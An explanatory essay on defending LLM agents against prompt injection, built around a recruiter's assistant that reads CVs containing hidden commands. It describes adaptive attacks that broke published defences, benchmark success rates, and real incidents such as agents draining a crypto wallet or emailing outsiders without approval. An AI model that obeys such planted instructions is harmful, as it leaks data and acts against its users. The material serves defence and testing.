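Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. A controlled study that Willison describes is stronger evidence. Each of 1,053 paid testers received one clearly dangerous request during a session, and only 13.6% refused it.

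Anthropic used the study to argue for auto mode, which screens actions automatically and would have blocked 89% of the same requests. In a separate test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but wants more independent confirmation. Auto mode also relies on a learned boundary rather than an enforced one.

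Another remedy is to ask people less often. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, propose measuring how many tasks an agent completes with no more than *k* approvals each:

$$\mathrm{TCR@}k = \frac{\text{tasks completed with at most } k \text{ approvals}}{\text{all tasks}}$$

One criticism of earlier studies is that they didn't let a person approve the actions that a protected agent was blocked from taking, while undefended agents could act freely. The gap between 84% and 50% in the FIDES test is an example. Allowing approvals would recover some of the lost tasks, and many real agents ask for approval anyway.

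The agent Prudentia extends FIDES by telling the planning model about the labels and policies so that the model can avoid unnecessary violations. It needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals on AgentDojo. It can also ask the user to endorse a whole document as trusted. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions.

Endorsing CVs would be dangerous, because a recruiter looking at the page can't see a command in white text. Having the recruiter approve each invitation is safer, but only if the recruiter has reliable information. A summary on the approval screen may also be false if it was written by the model that read the hidden command. The application should show the original page next to the extracted text, and ask for approval only on decisions the recruiter has time to check.

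### The case for treating the model as a black box

These designs are the strongest argument against the claim that a defender must first understand how a model generates text. The only fact about generation they rely on is that any text in the context may steer any part of the output. FIDES therefore gives a model's output the combined label of everything in the model's context, a rule that does not depend on how tokens, attention or sampling work.

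A black-box design also keeps working when the model changes. If the application can write only to addresses in the employer's records, the developer doesn't need to know how well the next model recognises roles or resists new attacks. The prompt restrictions in the concert-ticket test gave no assurance that they would hold with a different model.

The objection applies only to the stronger version of the claim, because the modest version already includes the one fact these designs need. Against the stronger version, the objection succeeds for actions that software can check.

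Understanding how models generate text can make a restricted agent more useful. For example, a score from an isolated model is safe to pass on only if software forces it to be a number, because a sentence in its place might contain another command. But providers offer format enforcement as a ready-made feature, so developers need to know when to use it, not how it works.

### What enforcement leaves open

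A false summary can do harm without any tool call. If the recruiter asks about a candidate's experience, a hidden command could make the assistant invent ten years of it, and the recruiter might then send the invitation themselves. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude this kind of attack from its goals. The patterns can at least limit the damage to the summary of one CV.

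Many useful tasks also require untrusted text to influence an action, such as inviting a candidate to an interview based on a score given to their CV. Narisetty and colleagues call this the deepest open problem for these designs, because nobody has a principled account of which of these tasks developers can secure. The usual solution is to ask the user to approve the action, which brings back the weaknesses of human approval.

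The labels may be wrong. These systems normally label everything in the user's request as trusted, including a pasted CV. The deployed form of FIDES also treats unlabelled data as trusted, so a developer who forgets a label can remove the protection without warning.

An agent can also reveal information through its choice of actions. Suppose it books a wheelchair-accessible room on a public calendar whenever a candidate's private file mentions a disability. The booking contains no text from the file, but anyone who sees the calendar can guess that the candidate has a disability. FIDES doesn't track this kind of leak, and CaMeL's designers demonstrated two leaks through indirect signals in their own system. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) adds that CaMeL's designers argue for its security from its design but do not prove it.

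These defences don't cover most jailbreaks either. Thursday's abusive letter would pass the checks on labels and recipients, because a trusted user asked for it. Enforcement helps when a user jailbreaks the model to do something they have no right to do, such as opening a colleague's files. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise giving an agent no more access than its user has, and software can apply that limit whatever the user persuades the model to write.

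## Testing a defence and reading the results

When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6, attacks succeeded 0.05% of the time in one test and almost half the time in another. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar gap in the model's system card, the safety test report that a laboratory publishes with a new model. Direct injections rarely worked, but attacks through tools and outside content worked more often.

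The developer of the recruiter's assistant can therefore learn very little from a success rate without knowing how the testers obtained it.

| What to find out | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Scenarios | An agent that reads and sends email gives an attacker more to aim at than a tool that only summarises |
| Attacker | A fixed list of old attacks is easier to resist than a person who has studied the defence |
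| Attempts | An attack that usually fails may still succeed once in a hundred tries |
| Safeguards | The model alone and the finished product can have very different rates |
| Useful work | An agent that never does anything resists every attack |

### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

The success rate of attacks on a defence can go from near zero to near 100% when the attacker changes. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. They used adaptive attacks, which an attacker adjusts to the defence, usually over many attempts, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

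| Defence | What it does | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks part of the prompt to separate it from the rest | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised against jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Every case tested |
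| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a secret test task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

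AgentDojo's stock attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign. Adaptive attacks on the same benchmark succeeded 95% of the time or more, so the increase came from the change in attacks.

The researchers also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the fixed attacks never succeeded, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the participants as a group succeeded every time. A single participant would presumably have done worse than the group, but an application on the open internet may also face hundreds of attackers.

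Nasr and colleagues attribute the low original figures to how designers test. Many designers use a list of known attacks while building a defence, then test it against similar attacks. Others run a general-purpose automated attack without adapting it to the defence. Research on image classifiers had the same problem years earlier, when classifiers trained against a fixed set of attacks repeatedly failed against new ones. Training worked better when the attacks kept improving throughout, which is also the idea behind OpenAI's GPT-Red.

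Adding more detectors didn't solve the problem either. If two detectors each miss one ordinary attack in 100 and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss one in 10,000. But an adaptive attacker keeps trying until an attack gets past both. The researchers got past combinations of detectors this way, though they still recommend detectors as limited protection against unsophisticated attacks.

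### How much access the attackers had

These attackers had advantages that most job candidates lack. Nasr and colleagues allowed themselves a large amount of computing, and the search attack on the detectors received each detector's confidence score as feedback. They wanted to know whether an attacker could break a defence at all, and did not measure the resources this would take. A candidate who hides a command in a CV may get one try, and no feedback except an invitation or a rejection weeks later. The 90% figures therefore don't predict how many hidden commands will succeed against a real recruiter's assistant.

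They are still relevant, because an attacker can often practise elsewhere. A candidate could set up a similar assistant with the same model, test hundreds of versions of a CV on it, and send the employer only the best one. Keeping the design secret gives limited protection. The automated attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time, even with no information about how MELON worked.

The researchers kept each defence's original style of test where they could, so the table isn't a ranking of the defences. PIGuard's 71% may be due to an easier test or a better detector. None of the 12 defences limits an agent's actions the way CaMeL and FIDES do, so the results are little evidence of how well those designs work. Five of the researchers had helped design CaMeL.

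The study also suggests that a good tester can find serious faults without knowing the mathematics of how a model generates text. Attacks calculated from a model's internals were unreliable, and the researchers generally recommend methods that work directly on text. The contest participants did better than the automated search, even though they had limited information about the systems they attacked.

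A strong test can show that a defence is broken, but no number of failed attacks can prove it unbreakable. Nasr and colleagues recommend that researchers try hard to break their own defence before publishing it and make it easy for others to try. They also checked successful attacks by hand, because an automatic grader is itself a model that an attack can fool.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

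If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$P_k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

For Claude Opus 4.5, this formula's estimate was slightly too high for ten attempts and much too high for 100. The Decoder reports that in a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security company, a single strong attack succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts a success rate of 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100, but the reported rates were 33.6% and 63%.

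The gap most likely exists because some scenarios are harder to attack than others. Suppose attacks never work in 37% of scenarios, and each attempt has a 7.5% chance of working in the other 63%. The average success rate for a single attempt is then 0.63 × 7.5%, or 4.7%. After ten attempts in each scenario, the attacker has succeeded in 54% of the vulnerable scenarios, which is 34% of all scenarios. After 100, the attacker has succeeded in almost every vulnerable scenario, but those make up only 63% of the total.

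This simple split comes very close to all three reported figures. Other mixtures would fit them too, so the match doesn't prove that 37% of the scenarios are safe. With *n* scenarios that each have their own success rate *p<sub>i</sub>*, the correct calculation is

$$P_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big]$$

This average is never higher than the result of putting the average rate into the simple formula, because once an attacker has succeeded in an easy scenario, further successes there add nothing to the total.

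Attempts within one scenario may also depend on each other. If an attacker keeps sending nearly the same text, the attempts may all fail for the same reason, which lowers the success rate further. If the attacker learns from each failure, later attempts are more likely to succeed, and the success rate can be higher than the formula predicts. Several of the defences that Deep and colleagues tested looked good after 25 rounds but leaked badly later. A developer should therefore measure the success rate over many attempts rather than calculate it from a single one.

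### Counting attempts or counting scenarios

The same test can produce a low or a high success rate, depending on whether the tester counts attempts or scenarios. For the coding test in the Claude Opus 5 system card, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. With the model's reasoning turned on and no extra safeguards, 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios, or about a third. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, about 27 scenarios would have had at least one, so the successes were concentrated in the scenarios where the model was more vulnerable.

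Which figure matters more depends on the attacker. Someone who targets one employer and can keep trying will care about the share of scenarios that eventually fail. Someone who plants one command on a popular web page gets only one try at each agent that reads it, so the success rate per attempt matters more. If that command works 0.2% of the time and 10,000 agents read it, about 20 will carry it out.

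A low success rate per attempt can also mean that most of the attempts were poor. Damianakis and Psounis collected the submissions to two public attack contests and found that about 2% of the distinct submissions achieved their goal. Most of the failures are weak evidence of what a skilled attacker could do.

An agent's environment can affect an attack's chance of success as much as the number of attempts does. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. An employer who saw only the coding result would badly underestimate the risk to an assistant that opens CVs on a screen.

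### Fixed attacks on recent models

Anthropic has since replaced its older Gray Swan benchmark because its models had come close to the maximum score. The replacement, the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, builds on a large public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. Their team included staff from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and two government institutes. The benchmark has 28 scenarios in which a successful injection would cause serious harm, such as leaking private data or making a payment. It uses 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models.

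The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts, as Anthropic reports it.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6. If attempts were independent, the success rates within 15 attempts would be about 3% and 38%. The reported 15-attempt rates are lower for both models, as they were for Opus 4.5.

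Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have included safeguards. Those would have helped the competitors, so they can't explain Opus 5's lead. The choice of attacks may have affected the results more. Anthropic warns that results for Gemini 3.1 Pro aren't comparable, because contestants had attacked that model directly while producing the attacks for the benchmark. A model added later is tested on attacks aimed at other models.

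The drop from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5 is a fair comparison because both models faced the same attacks in the same scenarios. The 63% for Opus 4.5 comes from a different benchmark with a different number of attempts, so the gap between it and Opus 5's 2.0% doesn't measure progress.

VentureBeat gives another example of figures that can't be compared directly. OpenAI had published a score of 0.963 for resistance to known attacks on one kind of application, and Anthropic had published a 31.5% success rate for adaptive attacks on Opus 4.8 in a browser. Subtracting OpenAI's score from 1 doesn't give a rate comparable to Anthropic's, because the attackers and tasks were different. Google's launch materials for Gemini 3 claimed stronger resistance to injection but gave no number.

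### Adaptive tests of recent models

Attackers described as "adaptive" can differ greatly in strength. Anthropic tested an earlier browser product with an attacker that tried and combined techniques already known to work. For the coding test of Opus 5, it used Shade, a Gray Swan tool that learns from its attempts. Shade had practised on the same 40 scenarios against earlier models before Anthropic used it to test the new models. An attacker that had practised on Opus 5 itself might have done better.

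Even so, the attack success rate with reasoning on fell sharply, from 7.03% of attempts against Opus 4.8 to 0.56% against Opus 5. Probes that check tool results before the model acts on them reduced Opus 5's rate to 0.18% and the number of broken scenarios from 13 to 4. In a separate test with a graphical interface, Shade broke one of 14 scenarios for Opus 5, with or without the probes. Fourteen scenarios are too few to detect a small effect from the probes.

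The browser test allowed ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. Professional testers supplied the attacks, and the success of each attack was checked automatically. "Auto mode" adds the probes and a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls.

| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, reasoning on | 31.5% | 81 | 1 |
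| Opus 4.8, reasoning off | 17.8% | 60 | 1 |
| Mythos 5, reasoning on | 29.7% | 71 | 0 |
| Opus 5, reasoning on | 3.70% | 11 | 0 |
| Opus 5, reasoning off | 4.30% | 15 | 0 |
| Sonnet 5, reasoning on | 0.93% | 9 | 0 |
| Sonnet 5, reasoning off | 1.01% | 7 | 0 |

The models rank differently in the browser test than on the IPI benchmark, so no single figure can rank them for every kind of work. Mythos 5 came close behind Opus 5 on the IPI benchmark, but an attacker succeeded in more than half of its browser scenarios. Sonnet 5 did best in the browser test but worse than both on the IPI benchmark.

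The effect of reasoning also depended on the task. Reasoning made Opus 4.8 easier to attack in the browser and harder to attack in the coding test, where the attack success rate was 17.44% with reasoning off. A developer who turns reasoning on or off after a test should repeat the test.

The zero in the last column, which The Decoder calls "a big deal", is a very good result, but it is mostly due to the safeguards, because auto mode had already reduced the number of broken scenarios for Opus 4.8 from 81 to one. The difference between one and zero is too small to show that the product became safer with Opus 5. The figures without safeguards are much better evidence that the model itself improved.

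Anthropic says its Cowork product, in which it ran these tests, always uses at least the probes. A developer who builds a separate agent on the same model without equivalent safeguards should expect results closer to the first two columns. The table has no column for completed tasks, so it doesn't show how often auto mode blocked legitimate actions.

### What zero successes can establish

Zero successes in 129 scenarios are compatible with a small but real failure rate. Suppose that the scenarios are independent draws from the situations an agent will meet, and that an attacker with ten attempts could succeed in a share *r* of those situations. The chance of seeing no successes is then (1 − *r*)<sup>129</sup>. The highest value of *r* that leaves at least a 5% chance of this result is

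$$r = 1-0.05^{1/129} \approx 2.3\%$$

So with 95% confidence, the true share is below about one scenario in 43. As a shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of scenarios gives nearly the same answer.

Counting all 1,290 attempts would give a misleading bound of about 0.23%. Ten attempts in one scenario aren't independent, because if the first fails, the second probably will too.

Even the 2.3% depends on an assumption that doesn't quite hold. Anthropic chose the scenarios deliberately and made sure that the agent would always see the attack. Real web pages would often be easier to handle, but they might also contain kinds of attack that were missing from the scenarios. The bound covers only chance variation among similar scenarios. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a related warning that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable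 in other settings.

### Newer models and fallback models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. It also reports that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. In tests of coding and computer use, it refused the smallest share of malicious requests of the models compared. A developer worried about both of the recruiter's incidents therefore has to check injection and misuse results separately.

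Other models have since appeared, including GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2. Their predecessors' results are a poor guide to their robustness, because a single update can change it a great deal. In the browser test with reasoning on, attacks succeeded about one eighth as often against Opus 5 as against Opus 4.8. A newer or more capable model is not necessarily safer, as Mythos 5's browser result shows.

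A product's name may not identify the model that an attack reaches, because safeguards can pass a request to a fallback model. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post on the earlier Fable 5.1, paddo (2026) points out that every successful attack in Anthropic's own attack tests ran on the fallback model. A test of only the main model would have missed all of them.

### Gaps in the benchmarks

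A benchmark can contain thousands of attacks and still leave out the kinds that attackers prefer. Damianakis and Psounis gathered 444,498 distinct attack instructions from 20 public datasets and sorted thousands of them by how the text misleads a model. Their taxonomy, PIAtlas, lists six mechanisms, including a false appearance of authority and a persuasive reason to comply.

Widely used agent benchmarks covered only part of this range of attack mechanisms. Participants in LLMail-Inject, a public contest that let them adapt their attacks, favoured mechanisms that the benchmarks include least. A defence could therefore do very well on a benchmark but be weakest against the attacks that attackers use most.

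PIAtlas is only an approximate map. A language model assigned the labels and people checked them, and the researchers present the six mechanisms as a hypothesis that new attacks could disprove. It is still useful to buyers, who can ask a seller how the test attacks were spread across different mechanisms.

Covering each type of attack once isn't enough either. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes injections along nine dimensions, including properties of the attack, the user's task and the surrounding system. It finds that existing benchmarks may cover individual categories but omit combinations of them. If each dimension had only two values, two carefully chosen scenarios could include every value but would cover only two of the 2<sup>9</sup>, or 512, possible combinations.

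The combination of injected text and application matters because the same sentence can be harmless in one application and dangerous in another. A line in a CV asking for an interview has no effect on a tool that only translates CVs, but it may cause an assistant that can send invitations to send one.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Benchmarks can also exaggerate how useful a protected agent remains. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 papers and found that tests mostly use tasks that the user's request fully specifies. A defence can therefore ignore every instruction in a document without lowering its score.

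Many real tasks don't work that way. An agent may have to follow instructions in a file, such as a configuration file or scoring guide, or choose its next step based on what it finds. For example, the recruiter's assistant should send an invitation only if the CV scores at least 7. Only a minority of AgentDojo's tasks are of this kind, including the banking tasks that FIDES could not complete.

Wang and colleagues built AgentPI, a benchmark of five kinds of context-dependent task, with attacks designed for each. None of the eight defences they tested combined strong, explainable security with a high rate of completed tasks and a short delay. Defences that controlled the agent's actions could enforce strict limits, but some cost up to three times as much to run as an unprotected agent, and others refused so early that the agent became unusable for complex tasks. Text filters were faster but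 gave no strong protection against more sophisticated attacks.

This shows that a defence can score well by discarding context that a real agent needs, much as SecAlign blocked injections while leaving its agent almost unable to work. It doesn't prove that the three aims are incompatible, because eight defences are a small sample and the survey stopped collecting papers in October 2025.

The survey also found that 14 of 37 papers on attacks used automated optimisation to find effective text, yet most tests of defences relied on attacks written from templates. Such tests leave out the attackers that Nasr and colleagues showed to be effective.

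### A test procedure for defenders

The developer of the recruiter's assistant could test a separate copy of it, with invented candidates and an email tool that sends nothing.

1. **Define failure.** List the outcomes that count, such as an invitation that the candidate's real qualifications don't justify, a message to the wrong address, or an abusive letter. Include a score that changes when someone adds a hidden command to an otherwise identical CV.
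2. **Measure normal work.** Run clean CVs with the defence off and then on. Record completed tasks, changed scores, false alarms, delay and cost. Include tasks where the assistant must follow a scoring guide or act on a document's contents.
3. **Run known attacks.** Use a published set that covers several mechanisms, and place the attacks in every source the assistant reads. Treat a good result as permission to go on to harder tests.
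4. **Bring in people who can adapt.** Explain the defence to skilled testers, and let them see results and try again. Fix the number of attempts or hours in advance, so that the developer can compare the next version fairly.
5. **Test the whole product.** Use the same model, settings, tools and safeguards that recruiters will use, and include any fallback model. Then turn the safeguards off one at a time to see which of them the result depends on.
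6. **Report two rates.** Give the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios with at least one success. Check the successes and a sample of the failures by hand.
7. **Put a bound on zero.** If no attack succeeds, divide 3 by the number of independent scenarios. Supporting a claim of less than 1% takes about 300 scenarios without a success, and the claim applies only to scenarios and attackers like those in the test.
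8. **Repeat after changes.** Run the test again when the model, the system prompt, a tool or a safeguard changes, and add every successful attack to the set of known ones.

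## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable

However well the recruiter's assistant does in tests, a hidden command may still occasionally work on it. Whether the employer can accept that risk depends on how often people try and how much harm a successful attempt would do. The employer has reason to wait for a complete defence only if one is possible.

### How common injections are on the web

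*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections. It found 27,860 matches, of which 12,075 were real injections. Many of the others came from tutorials or articles about prompt injection. The real injections were on 285 of the 24.8 million hosts scanned, or about one in 87,000.

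The sites' own operators had planted 80.6% of this text, often to stop AI companies from reusing their content or to expose bots. Some hiring systems contain injections meant to catch applicants who apply through an agent. Most of the text did not target private data. In a larger collection of 15,387 injections, which added results from two other search services, 13 tried to steal data and 48 promoted a job candidate.

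The researchers also tested how often 13 models obeyed such text while summarising a page. The rate reached 8% for smaller models that received plain text, but was 0.2% to 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure. The recruiter's assistant may therefore be at greater risk, because it reads plain text extracted from PDFs.

A search for known phrases misses attacks worded differently, and a public archive contains no private email and few CVs. The upper estimate is that one CV in a thousand contains hidden commands, which may make them about 100 times as common in CVs as injections are on the web.

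Google searched several editions of the same archive and measured a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. It gives no counts, so the percentage doesn't show how common these injections are. Most attempts were crude, and many looked like pranks or experiments. Google still expects more and better attacks, because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can automate their work.

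### From planted text to proven harm

Planted text is evidence that somebody attempted an attack, and a demonstration shows that an attack can work under the demonstrator's conditions, but neither establishes that anyone suffered a loss.

A report by the security company Zscaler combines the first two. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) says that Zscaler found two real campaigns on the web. One used fake software documentation to tell coding agents to buy a $3 licence key. Zscaler then tested its own agent on the page with 26 models, and the agent paid when running on four of them. Zscaler chose the models and built the agent, so the result doesn't mean that 15% of real agents would pay. The company also sells protection against such attacks.

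Counts of newly disclosed weaknesses need similar care. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams broke AI agents in about ten days of July 2026. A team from Manifold Security showed that another browser extension could forge a click and make Claude for Chrome read a user's email. TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript* says Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May and still found it in the version released on 7 July. The flaw is serious, but it is an ordinary software flaw, because Claude for Chrome didn't check whether the click was real and the attack didn't depend on planted text misleading the model.

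The four attacks that the security company Adversa AI lists involve ChatGPT's connections to other services, the poisoning of agents' memory, Claude for Chrome, and forged clicks in browser extensions. The last two are listed separately, but the Claude flaw that Constantin describes was a forged click, so the four attacks are not four new kinds of prompt injection.

In August, researchers at the Black Hat security conference demonstrated attacks on ChatGPT Atlas and Claude in Chrome that used planted text. PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* reports that the attacks reached email and files, and that approval prompts didn't reliably stop them. The research didn't confirm widespread exploitation.

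OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, reports that in May 2026 an attacker sent a prompt through X that led the agents Grok and Bankrbot to transfer tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000 out of a cryptocurrency wallet. The entry attributes the loss to the wallet's permissions as well as the handling of prompts. A spending limit in ordinary software would have capped the loss.

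Public cases of proven harm are still few compared with demonstrated attacks. This is only modestly reassuring, because some victims may not notice an attack or may choose not to disclose it.

### Why one kind of filter can't be complete

In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) proved that filters of a certain kind always let something through. They checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step.

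Their filter is a function *D* that rewrites each prompt *x* before the model reads it. A score *f*(*x*) measures how badly the model behaves on that prompt, and the prompt counts as safe if the score is below a threshold τ. A developer might want the filter to have three properties:

- **Continuity:** similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- **Usefulness:** safe prompts pass through unchanged, so *D*(*x*) = *x* whenever *f*(*x*) < τ.
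- **Completeness:** every prompt is safe after filtering, so *f*(*D*(*x*)) < τ for all *x*.

No filter can have all three if the score is continuous and the space of prompts is connected (all in one piece) and contains both safe and unsafe prompts.

To see why, suppose prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, each number is its own score, and the threshold is 0.5. The filter has to leave every number below 0.5 unchanged because those prompts are safe. A continuous filter can't jump at 0.5, so it must leave 0.5 unchanged too. But 0.5 isn't below the threshold, so the filter isn't complete.

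A single prompt exactly at the threshold might be harmless, so the researchers also looked at its neighbours. Suppose the score changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, and the filter stretches distances by a factor of at most *K*. If *z* is the unchanged prompt at the threshold, then for every other prompt

$$f(D(x)) \ge \tau - LK\,d(x,z)$$

where *d* is the distance between the two. With *L* and *K* both equal to 1, the filter can't bring a prompt at a distance of 0.01 from *z* below a score of 0.49. If the score rises steeply enough beyond the threshold, a whole region of prompts stays unsafe.

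The result does not apply if the filter's output can jump. In the example, a filter could replace every prompt from 0.5 upwards with 0, and it would then be both useful and complete. A classifier that blocks or allows each request jumps in this way. Real prompts are also sequences of separate tokens rather than points on a line. For a finite set of prompts, Bhatt and colleagues proved that a useful and complete filter must turn at least two different prompts into the same prompt. This is hardly a drawback if the filter replaces attacks with a blank message and the application logs the original first.

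The researchers say their theorem also leaves room for better training, new model architectures, output filters and human review. The theorem is a good reason to distrust a product that promises to rewrite every prompt into a safe one, but it doesn't show that all defences must fail. For a blocking filter, the difficulty is instead identifying which prompts to block.

### When an honest message and an attack look the same

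*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that an agent often can't tell from a text alone whether it should act on it. For example, a job candidate might write in a covering letter that the hiring manager has already approved an interview. The agent should send the invitation if this is true, but if the candidate made it up, the sentence is an attack, even though it contains no command.

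In their formal version, the agent in situation *w* observes

$$O(w) = (z(w), u(w))$$

where *z* is the evidence it has verified and *u* is everything it hasn't. If the honest and the dishonest letter lead to the same observation, the assistant must send the invitation with the same probability *a* in both cases. It wrongly refuses the honest candidate with probability 1 − *a* and wrongly invites the dishonest one with probability *a*. The two error rates always add up to 1. An assistant that invites only 10% of such candidates turns away 90% of the honest ones.

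This doesn't prove that every application will meet such a pair. If the software can look up the hiring manager's approval in the employer's records, the two situations no longer look the same. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this, but point out that each check covers only some claims and that an attacker can invent others. The recruiter's assistant can avoid most of the problem because it needs few facts that only a candidate can supply, but an agent that runs someone's whole inbox has far more claims to judge.

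The argument would apply equally to a human assistant with the same information. It doesn't depend on tokens or sampling, so it doesn't support the stronger claim about understanding generation.

Confirming the sender isn't enough either. In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool returned error messages telling AI agents to provide details such as the user's login name and the agent's own instructions, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). The messages did come from Alibaba Cloud, which called them a measure against automated abuse and promised to stop. There is no evidence that any agent complied.

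Some of the mistakes that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian measured were avoidable, though. In 100 scenarios, a colleague's message combined a task the agent was allowed to do with a request to email an outsider, which the user hadn't approved. GPT-5.4 sent the email in 34% of scenarios and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. Neither did so once the user had stated that external messages needed approval, and GPT-5.2's rate fell from 65% to 12%. Developers should therefore state such limits explicitly and enforce the important ones in software.

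### Unsolved, but increasingly rare

David C thinks prompt injection may never have a full remedy like the one for SQL injection. He advises that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs". He also fears a repeat of what happened with SQL injection, which peaked around 2010 and became rare only after a decade of breaches.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares the problem to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, also rejects the idea that a company can solve it and move on. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports the same view from Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor, who points to the lack of enforced boundaries inside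 a prompt. Fogel works for a security company, but OpenAI sells agents and reaches much the same conclusion.

The best recent models resist more than 99% of attempts on some benchmarks, and no attack succeeded in Anthropic's browser test of Opus 5 with all safeguards on. For someone deciding whether to use an agent, an improvement this large may matter more than the lack of a guarantee, just as people use email even though nobody has eliminated scams.

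These positions are compatible because one is about guarantees and the other is about rates. But the low rates depend on who is attacking. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's ordinary test emails misled Claude Sonnet 4.6 less than 1% of the time, while emails that an automated attacker adapted to the model eventually succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios. Newer models may do much better against the same attacker, but a low rate on a fixed benchmark doesn't show that they do.

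### A calculation for the recruiter's assistant

For each kind of attack *i*, let *n<sub>i</sub>* be the number of attempts per year, *p<sub>i</sub>* the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *L<sub>i</sub>* the loss from a success. The expected loss per year is

$$E = \sum_i n_i\,p_i\,L_i$$

The numbers in this example are invented. The employer receives 20,000 CVs a year, and 20 of them contain a command to send an interview invitation. Each command has a 5% chance of working, and a wasted interview costs $400. Another two CVs contain a command to email other candidates' files to a stranger. Each of these commands has a 1% chance of working, and a leak costs $500,000.

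The false invitations cost 20 × 5% × $400, or $400 a year. The leaks cost 2 × 1% × $500,000, or $10,000 a year, even though they are much less likely.

If the developer removes the email tool, the recruiter has to send 1,000 invitations by hand, which costs $2,000 at three minutes each and $40 an hour. Suppose the recruiter also notices half of the undeserved scores while sending them. A third option is to keep the tool but let it send only a standard invitation to the address in the employer's records, which costs $500 a year to maintain. Without any assistant, people would need 1,000 hours to read the CVs.

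| Design (invented figures) | False invitations | Leaked files | Extra work | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant can send any email | $400 | $10,000 | $0 | $10,400 |
| Standard invitations only | $400 | $0 | $500 | $900 |
| No email tool | $200 | $0 | $2,000 | $2,200 |
| No assistant | $0 | $0 | $40,000 | $40,000 |

Removing the email tool saves $8,200 a year overall, and restricting it saves $9,500. The zeros for leaked files depend on email being the only way for data to leave.

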